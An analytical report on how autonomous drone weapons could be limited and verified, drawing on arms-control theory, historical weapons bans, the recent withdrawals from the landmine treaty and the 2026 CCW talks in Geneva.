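| Verification zones | Whether AI can control selected functions, such as firing | The code for those functions | An army can change the code after the visit |
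| Chip inspection | Whether the weapon contains chips designed for AI | Some details of the hardware | Ordinary processors can also run AI |
| Hashing | Whether the code has changed since the last inspection | Almost nothing about the code | Every honest update changes the hash |
| Scrambled code | The same, by comparing unreadable copies that still run | What the code can do and some of its structure | In 2021, experts could unscramble such code in about a day |
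| Radiation monitoring | Whether the electronics give off unfamiliar signals when the code runs | Little about the code | Wear, radar and jammers also change the signals |

Verification zones would let an army keep most of its software secret, and inspectors would assume that the secret parts contained AI. They would read only the code that controls the weapon's release and trace where its commands come from. A "checkpoint" in the software could let a navigation program pass on a target's coordinates while blocking any order to fire that didn't come from a person.

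This would suit a large drone that carries missiles, though Mittelsteadt warns that armies would probably have to redesign their weapons to make it work. It would suit the border drones much less well, because when a drone attacks by flying into something, the steering software carries out the attack and there may be no separate order to fire. Designers could require a human command to arm the warhead, but a pilot would have to send it before losing the link, and the software might still change targets afterwards.

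Chip inspection has a similar problem. Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first check and accepts that small drones may not need special chips. Terminal guidance may use the same chip as autonomous targeting, so finding that chip wouldn't show that a drone was breaking the agreement.

Hashing and radiation monitoring could detect changes made between inspections, but inspectors would have trouble using them to tell honest changes from forbidden ones. An army that updated its drones every few months to keep up with enemy jamming would have to invite inspectors back often. A device that computes hashes on board would also need to examine the code the drone is actually running. Otherwise, the army could give the device the approved version while the drone ran another.

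The evidence for radiation monitoring comes from a different task, detecting malicious software. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a nearly identical method caught it more than 99% of the time, but he doesn't say how often the method raised a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of compliant drones, a fleet of 5,000 would set off 50 false alarms, and the rate might well be higher near the jammers on a tense border. Mittelsteadt offers all these methods as ideas for engineers to develop, and several of the devices were theoretical when he wrote.

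### Watching the data centres

More recent proposals tend to focus on how developers train AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and special hardware might use cryptography to show how much computing a run used without revealing how the training worked. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

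Large data centres are easier to find than software because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. But a party that wanted to cheat could hide a data centre or split one training run among several companies or countries. It might also find a more efficient method that produced a forbidden capability with a permitted amount of computing. Daley adds that if inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

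This kind of monitoring could help with the very capable AI agents that might one day direct fleets of drones, but it would do almost nothing about the border drones. Software that recognises trucks needs far less computing than the largest AI models and can run on a cheap minicomputer like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

### What else the inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to inspections is that they reveal more than whether a state is cheating. A visit that confirms a base holds no forbidden weapons can also show how best to attack it. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

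They set out the problem in a model in which one state can arm secretly and the other monitors it. In simplified form, cheating doesn't pay if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains if it succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. The expression in brackets is the total chance that the rival finds out, because the model assumes that a successful attempt becomes obvious. The table uses invented values, with *S* = 4 and *k* = 1.

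| Gain from success (*G*) | Chance of success (*λ*) | Detection needed (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 60% | 88% |

So a state needs closer monitoring when its rival can arm more quickly or would gain more from cheating. A software update could let a rival add autonomy quickly. It may also violate the model's assumption that a successful effort to arm becomes obvious, since the rival could keep a finished update secret until it attacked.

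Monitoring also has an upper limit. Suppose that any inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. In the second row, the two states could still agree on a detection rate between 50% and 60%. In the third row, they could not agree on any rate, because the inspections needed to reassure one state would endanger the other. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough.

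The upper limit might be quite low for the border drones. An inspector who opened one could learn its radio frequencies, what its camera can see and which vehicles its software recognises. The other army could use this to build better jammers and decoys. Better jammers would give the inspected army a stronger reason to install the forbidden update.

Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which Daley describes, helps explain why some technologies are worse than others in this respect. They consider how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its factory may contain many trade secrets. Small drones seem closer to the fermenter. Farmers and film crews fly similar machines,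 armies use them for many purposes, and the software that makes them autonomous is harder to recognise than the drones themselves.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools which improve monitoring can also improve espionage, and so make an agreement harder to reach. Daley adds that states must worry about what a rival's future AI might infer from data they hand over today. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way the inspected state can check. American negotiators did something similar in the 1980s with a sensor at a missile factory's exit, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The glass boxes follow the same principle, but it is much harder to apply to a drone whose forbidden part is a few files among many.

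A neutral inspectorate could keep the secrets it learned, but both states would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection team in Iraq.

### Limits that others can see from outside

Some limits need few or no inspectors, because countries can check them with satellites, radar and ordinary spying. Coe and Vaynman give the example of warships, which are large and look different from civilian ships. Drones that need runways are a bit like warships in this respect, unlike small quadcopters that soldiers can carry in a backpack.

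Counting drones also shows only how many a state has, not how many are autonomous. A useful limit on numbers would therefore have to include piloted drones. Gubrud and Altmann thought that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be straightforward to verify, because most have no room for a person. It would also be among the hardest bans to persuade states to accept, since Ukraine, for example, would have to give up one of its main weapons against a much larger army.

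Limits on size and range are easier to check than limits on software. A fixed-wing drone that can fly 250 kilometres looks very different from a quadcopter that can fly only 10. Outsiders can estimate a drone's range from its wings, engine and fuel, and they may be able to watch its test flights. A cheat could evade a range limit by launching short-range drones from a truck near the border, but that would expose the truck.

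Rules about placement look more promising. If both armies kept their attack drones at least 60 kilometres from the border, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would need at least half an hour to reach it. The rule would cover piloted and autonomous drones alike, so inspectors would not have to read the drones' code. A similar zone around nuclear bases and early-warning radars would protect the targets whose loss might cause the most panic, and the country that owned them could watch the surrounding airspace itself. Satellites would probably miss small drones in a barn inside the zone, but they would have a better chance of spotting the launchers, trucks and crews needed for a large attack.

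The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but compliance with it would be much harder to check. Sauer mentions a version that would allow such weapons to attack only equipment. The permitted targets would be listed in the software, where outsiders can't see them. Investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because it was unencrypted, and anyone cheating carefully would encrypt it. An attack on people wouldn't prove that software chose them, because pilots also use drones to attack people.

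Insiders could expose violations that satellites can't see. Gubrud and Altmann proposed national laws that would oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. Converting a whole fleet would probably involve so many programmers and technicians that one of them would talk, at least in a country where it was safe to do so. Open societies would therefore be easier to monitor than closed ones, which is one reason a democracy might hesitate to sign.

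### When imperfect checks are enough

Even together, these methods would not catch every violation, but they might not have to. Mittelsteadt points out that verification can deter a state that is unsure whether it could cheat undetected. A state with a 20% chance of being caught each year would have about a 67% chance of being caught within five years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that early nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

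A limit needs less monitoring when a state would gain less by breaking it. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a country that already faces a hundred. A limit on autonomous weapons could similarly reduce the gain from cheating by allowing terminal guidance and drones that search for targets but wait for a person's approval. A state that cheated would then gain only the advantages that come from removing that person, which evidence from Ukraine suggests are modest much of the time.

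They could be much larger in the first hours of a war, when a surprise attack or heavy jamming might make hidden software very valuable. An agreement that is safe enough in peacetime could therefore fail when a government most needed it. Deciding how much of this danger to accept is as much a political judgment as a technical one. In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, seismologists did not choose the number of yearly inspections that each side proposed. Daley recalls that the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven.

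*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit particular uses if they agreed clearly on what was banned and could check each other's compliance. Sauer similarly suggests that arms control may have to regulate practices when counting hardware wouldn't help. On the disputed border, such a rule might forbid autonomous attacks in peacetime and keep attack drones out of a zone on each side.

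Either army could secretly keep the update on a server, but until someone installs it, it can't cause a drone to attack a stray patrol or a school bus misidentified as a troop carrier. Those dangers would arise only if the army flew autonomous drones near the border, where its rival could shoot one down and examine it. The rule could therefore make an accidental war less likely even if neither government saw the other's code. It would give much less protection against a government that had already decided to attack.

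## What happened to earlier weapons bans?

Governments have tried many times to give up a weapon, but their agreements have often broken down once a war started or seemed likely. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed dozens of attempts, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the treaties of the Cold War. They concluded that states want to limit a weapon when its cruelty, harm to civilians or danger to stability seems to outweigh its usefulness, and that usefulness counts for most. Whether the limit works depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can see violations, and how many countries have to take part. They argue that once a war has begun, fear of retaliation restrains armies much more than the law does.

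| Limit | Usefulness of the weapon | Could rivals see a violation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Unknown at the time | Yes | Failed in the First World War |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Very high | Usually | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Low against troops with masks, higher against anyone else | Use yes, production often not | Mostly kept |
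| Biological weapons, 1972 | Uncertain | Production no | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Some, but armies had alternatives | Use probably | Kept so far |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | High for a country that fears invasion | Use usually | Widely kept, but five states have left |

Most of these cases can't really test the theory, because Scharre and Lamberth used them to develop it. They also had some freedom in judging how horrible each weapon was, and they admit it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are a fairer test because they came after the theory.

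### Rules that collapsed in wartime

In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, and they renewed it in 1907. They feared attacks on undefended cities far behind the front. Within weeks of the outbreak of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing each other's cities. Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain and did little military damage, but the hope that bombing would be effective was enough for governments to abandon the ban.

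The next attempt at restraint lasted a little longer. In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended, and Poland could do little to retaliate. But Hitler forbade attacks on British cities for fear of reprisals. Britain was already bombing German industry, so inaccurately that it hit the surrounding towns. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany replied with the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and emotion, because neither government had made a calculated decision to start a war on cities. A single stray drone could end a limit on autonomous weapons in the same way.

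The submarine rules failed because submarine crews could hardly obey them and survive. Under the 1936 London Protocol, a submarine had to warn a merchant ship before attacking and make sure its crew would be safe. But a submarine had no room for rescued sailors, and it had to surface to give a warning, which let the merchant ship ram it or open fire. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war. But Britain armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could radio a submarine's position to the British navy. Within weeks, Germany was allowing attacks without warning on some merchant ships. The United States didn't try to comply, and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

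A rule that every attack drone must keep a working link to a person might come under similar pressure. An army would have to do without autonomy when jamming made autonomy most valuable, and its enemy could make the rule harder to obey by jamming more, much as Britain did by arming its merchant ships.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have lasted better than rules about how to use them. Delegates at the 1899 Hague conference voted down a ban proposed by Russia, at a time when many of them expected submarines to do little except defend coasts. Britain tried again in 1921–22, when everyone knew what submarines could do, and France and others refused. States may find it easiest to ban a weapon before they know its value, when they also have the least reason to think a ban is urgent.

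### Gas, germs and lasers

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters opened by hand. Germany argued that this broke no rule because it had fired no projectiles. Britain was using chlorine within months. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead, and did not change the outcome.

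A broader ban followed in 1925. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but barely used chemical weapons on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons: armies had learned that gas wouldn't win battles, and each expected the others to retaliate with gas. The exceptions support the second reason, because the victims couldn't retaliate in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and the Nazis murdered people in gas chambers. Decades later, Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons against Syrians, before and after Syria joined the 1993 treaty that bans possessing them. But fear of retaliation doesn't always prevent chemical attacks, since both sides used gas in the Iran–Iraq war.

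The powers that held back from using gas still had stockpiles of it, which made retaliation believable. Their position was closer to researching autonomous weapons without fielding them than to giving them up. Leaders could also keep gas in central depots, out of reach of junior officers. An army that had the border update ready would find it harder to keep control of the software, because so many units already have suitable drones.

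The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" leaves little to argue about, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and under what circumstances.

Germ weapons are much easier to hide, because a violation can stay inside a laboratory. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was building its second generation of biological weapons when it signed, and continued the programme into the 1990s.

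Scharre and Lamberth still count this ban among the most successful ever. That seems generous, since one of the two superpowers broke the treaty for about 20 years, but it is easier to defend if success means that armies don't use germs in war. The cheating did the United States less harm than it might have, probably because American nuclear weapons would have deterred an attack. A state with no other protection would have been in much more danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's problems with those of military AI and warns that limits without credible checks may add little to anyone's security.

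Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent for campaigners against autonomous weapons. In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. No army has put such lasers into service since, though many could have built them. But armies give up very little under the ban, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily and have many other ways to disable him. Sauer, who favours a ban on autonomous weapons, grants that this comparison "carries only so far". Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, and companies and universities develop much of the technology for civilian purposes.

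### The landmine treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, so the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is arguably the closest thing to an existing ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Governments first tried to regulate these mines through the CCW. Armies had to keep them away from towns or mark the minefields, but many did neither. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban when the convention's parties met in 1995, and because the parties decide by consensus, they tightened the rules only modestly the next year. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how campaigners worked with a group of small and middle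 powers that had decided to bypass the consensus rule. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

The Mine Ban Treaty changed behaviour widely even though some countries, including the United States, never joined. Ninety-four countries have destroyed all their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years the United States also followed much of the treaty. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones.

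Good timing may explain part of this success. Scharre and Lamberth point out that after the Cold War, many governments may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. And the American restraint didn't last. President Biden agreed in 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the limits on where American forces may use them.

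### Why five countries left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became full members of the Ottawa Convention between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the convention to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Finland's prime minister announced a similar decision in April.

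Lithuania's parliamentary speaker, Saulius Skvernelis, cited his country's long border with unfriendly states and complained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". But TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reports that Estonia's defence minister had no current plans to use the mines, so Estonia seems to have left the treaty mainly to keep the option open.

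Poland has been the most explicit about what it wants antipersonnel mines for. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, called them one of the most important parts of the defences it is building on its borders with Russia and Belarus, but said Poland would lay them only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression". The prime minister, Donald Tusk, promised that Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours, as The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports. Poland finished destroying its old stockpile in 2016. It now intends to acquire almost 15 million new antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

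A state that leaves must give six months' notice. The Baltic states' exits took effect on 27 December 2025, which the mine-clearance charity MAG said it regretted. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The treaty now has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined recently.

Lithuania had also left the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, citing the Russian threat. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible. One exit might likewise make another more likely, but fear of Russia is enough to explain both of Lithuania's.

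The treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The other members replied in December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine has carried on regardless. The National reports that Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, found Ukraine making and using antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed and some dropped by drones.

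Some countries may have left the treaty sooner because it barred them from leaving during a war. If Poland had waited for Russia to attack, it would have faced Ukraine's choice between obeying the treaty and breaking it. A limit on autonomous weapons with a similar clause would be harder to abandon during a war, but it would give members that fear a war a reason to leave before it starts.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. It is too early to measure the effect on civilians. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but about half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty.

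It is also too early to say whether leaving the treaty has made the five countries safer. The treaty never banned anti-vehicle mines, so any added security from leaving can come only from antipersonnel mines.

Scharre and Lamberth's theory fits this case fairly well. They noted in 2022 that Finland and Ukraine had suggested leaving the mine ban as early as 2014, and that Russia's neighbours might come to doubt the bargain. Mines became more useful to countries that feared a Russian invasion, though they were no less horrible and the rule was no less clear. A weapon's usefulness therefore varies between countries, and a ban can suit most of its members while failing the ones most likely to fight. A threatening neighbour doesn't always make a country leave, though, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in.

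### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

People who warn against disarming often cite Ukraine, which gave up much more. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads there. In December 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996, and Russia took Crimea in 2014.

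The lesson depends partly on whether Ukraine could ever have used the weapons. They were on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would also have struggled to maintain the warheads without Russian help, and the long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States, not a neighbour. But Ukraine had built some of those missiles, and its engineers might have managed to bypass the codes or reuse the nuclear material given enough time. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because he didn't expect anything else to reliably deter Russia.

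Mearsheimer's fear of Russia looks well founded now. But Ukraine didn't have a working deterrent to keep. It would have had to build one while its economy was collapsing, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Nobody can know how that would have turned out, and Russia might have attacked before the deterrent was ready.

Ukraine's case is strong evidence that a written promise is a poor substitute for a means of defence, since the memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. It is much weaker evidence against mutual limits, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons while Ukraine gave up its share. Reversing the decision would also have required a new nuclear programme, which is far harder than catching up in drones.

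### Where autonomous weapons fit

By Scharre and Lamberth's tests, autonomous weapons look harder to ban than blinding lasers and probably harder than mines. Their advantage over supervised drones is probably greatest in the first hours of a war, when governments would be most tempted to break a limit.

Unlike gas or blinding lasers, autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury, since an autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a piloted one. The moral objection is to letting software decide whom to kill, which Sauer describes as an affront to human dignity. In 2016 he saw a taboo beginning to form. It could grow stronger after a disaster, since governments didn't fully understand the horror of gas until armies used it. Scharre and Lamberth's broad definition of horror also includes danger to stability, which helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit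 missile defences in 1972. But only those two governments had to agree, whereas many countries can build autonomous drones.

Retaliation is the clearest difference between gas and autonomous weapons. A government considering gas in 1940 had to expect a new kind of suffering in return. A government that switches its drones to autonomous attack can expect its rival to do the same, but the added harm may be small if the rival's piloted drones are already attacking its troops. The rival also may not know that the attacks were autonomous. Doctors can recognise a gas attack from the victims, but the dispute over Libya showed how hard it is to tell from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.

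It is also late for a pre-emptive ban. The laser protocol banned weapons that armies didn't yet have, but Russia and Ukraine already appear to have some autonomous drones.

Some limits can still work. Scharre and Lamberth note that governments never tried to ban industrial technology from war, but they succeeded in restricting particular products of it, such as expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth also find that detailed rules hold up better in peacetime than in battle. A rule that keeps attack drones away from a border would therefore be more likely to hold before a war than during one.

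They also advise defining a new weapon by its purpose, because technical details go out of date. In 1868, European governments banned exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire small exploding rounds at equipment, but they still generally avoid bullets designed to explode inside a person. By the same reasoning, a ban on weapons designed to find and attack people should stay useful longer than one that lists particular sensors or kinds of software.

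The wording of exceptions also matters. The cluster munitions treaty says that members may never use cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but its definition leaves out some weapons that release fewer than ten small bombs. Each bomb must be able to detect and engage a single target, and must destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. Australia insisted on wording that let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bombs of this kind. These bombs find their own targets, so they would probably count as a simple form of autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Negotiators allowed them for humanitarian reasons, because they seemed less likely to leave unexploded bombs behind.

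## What limits do states accept today?

No treaty limits autonomous weapons as a class, although the ban on anti-personnel mines covers one crude kind. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could have started negotiating a treaty at their review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 21 November 2026. Instead, they agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument", which could mean a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines.

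### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations at once. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to the Reuters story *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in The Jerusalem Post, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. The CCW works by consensus, so the opponents could block the rules without winning a vote. Campaigners complained mainly about Russian obstruction that week, according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* in the Los Angeles Times.

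Part of the dispute was over the mandate's wording. Some delegations rejected "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the word as "develop", probably because of translation.) The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that a group of government experts will draw up the instrument and recommend its legal force. They could recommend a protocol, a binding addition to the convention like the one on blinding lasers.

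The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are reasonable. Under their previous mandate, from 2023, the experts could formulate only "elements" of an instrument, and now they can write the instrument itself. But governments that wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse a treaty in 2028.

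### What the experts had already agreed

The experts can build on a non-binding set of elements that they adopted by consensus on 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated this interpretation before the final session, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

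An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of their targets. In den Bosch explained that, under the final definition, a weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack give it a category of objects and it selects which ones to attack, but not if they have already picked out a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

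The Harpy would presumably count as an autonomous weapon. A Hornet drone might too, even in a Ukrainian unit whose officers approve every attack, if its software would allow it to attack without their approval.

The governmental experts found it easier to define these weapons than to restrict them. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that was stronger in several ways than the text the experts adopted.

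| Subject | July draft | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgment | Required, with practical guidance | Required, with less guidance |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Required | Left out |
| Weapons designed to target people | No prohibition | No prohibition |

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down". Some useful parts remain, including measures against bias and a statement that people can't transfer accountability to a machine. In den Bosch also said that the text requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This requirement overlaps with predictability but is weaker, because an officer might understand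 that a weapon sometimes behaves erratically.

Dropping the prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects didn't make them legal, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. But without the prohibition, each army decides for itself how predictable its weapons have to be. An army could use its own test results to claim that a drone was predictable enough, and other governments would have no agreed standard for disputing the claim.

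Even the central phrase is a compromise. In March the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, an account from a group that campaigns for a treaty. Diplomats describing the September text mostly spoke of "control and human judgment", which keeps "control" but doesn't put "human" before it. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that it didn't read the text as requiring constant, direct human control, and that "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has.

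Another limitation of the elements, which attracted less attention, is that nearly all of them concern compliance with the laws of war, which protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. These laws don't prevent an attack on a military target from starting a larger war. In the invented border clash, the drones attacked a gun and a launch site, both military targets. Their software could have met a strict standard of accuracy and still caused the same 15 deaths and crisis.

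### What governments say they want

Governments met the week after the experts finished to prepare for the November conference, and set out their positions on the next step. The table quotes an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and some of the quotations are an interpreter's words rather than the speaker's own.

| Country | In its own words | What it wanted next |
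|---|---|---|
| Russia | No "convincing arguments" for new "restrictions or prohibitions" | More discussion, with each state choosing its own form of control |
| United States | "the group simply needs more time to make more progress" | Several more years of legal and technical work |
| China | "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work" | Whatever the parties could agree on |
| India | "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" | More deliberation, and no competing forum |
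| Israel | "constructive discussion in future mandates" | More discussion, with the legal force left open |
| Austria | "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" | Negotiation of a protocol |
| Mexico | "The time has come to move from deliberation to negotiation" | Negotiation of prohibitions and regulations |

Russia made the fullest case against new rules, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. The United States was more encouraging in tone, praising the agreed definition and suggesting that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. But Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty.

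Existing law bans indiscriminate attacks whether a person or a program chose the target, so the claim that existing law is enough is partly right. But it sets no numerical limit on how long or how far a weapon may search for targets unsupervised, so armies can disagree about what is allowed.

India argues more from security. It told the meeting that countries "inhabit different security realities", which is hard to deny. A rule that hardly affects New Zealand might matter a great deal to a country whose hostile neighbours have drones.

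China didn't say whether it wanted binding rules. Ukraine didn't speak in the debate, although it has more experience with these weapons than almost any other country. Its suspension of the mine ban suggests that it would be reluctant to give up anything useful during the war. But it might accept a rule that requires a person to approve attacks, because at least one of its leading drone units says it already does this.

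Several governments took positions between the two camps. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards one everybody could accept. Norway wanted to negotiate an instrument that combined binding rules with practical guidelines. The ICRC's representative repeatedly told the meeting that the experts' old mandate was finished.

### Counting the supporters

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States joining Russia in voting against. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution in which,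 by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

These totals exaggerate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions aren't binding and a government can vote for talks without intending to accept the result. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, barely more than half of its 128 members. By November, Reuters put the number in favour of binding rules at around 100. Support is clearly broad and probably growing, but weakest among the countries that build the most weapons.

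### The American rule

The flexible wording that American diplomats wanted in Geneva resembles their own government's policy. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in practice the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer may need to supervise a weapon less over open sea that holds only enemy warships than over a town.

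The rule doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Officers can also exercise judgment earlier, when they decide what the weapon may attack, where to send it and whether to launch it. This is sensible for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But a drone could also satisfy the rule even if nobody could contact it after launch.

Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. The United States therefore already accepts, as national policy, some limits that treaty supporters want to make international law.

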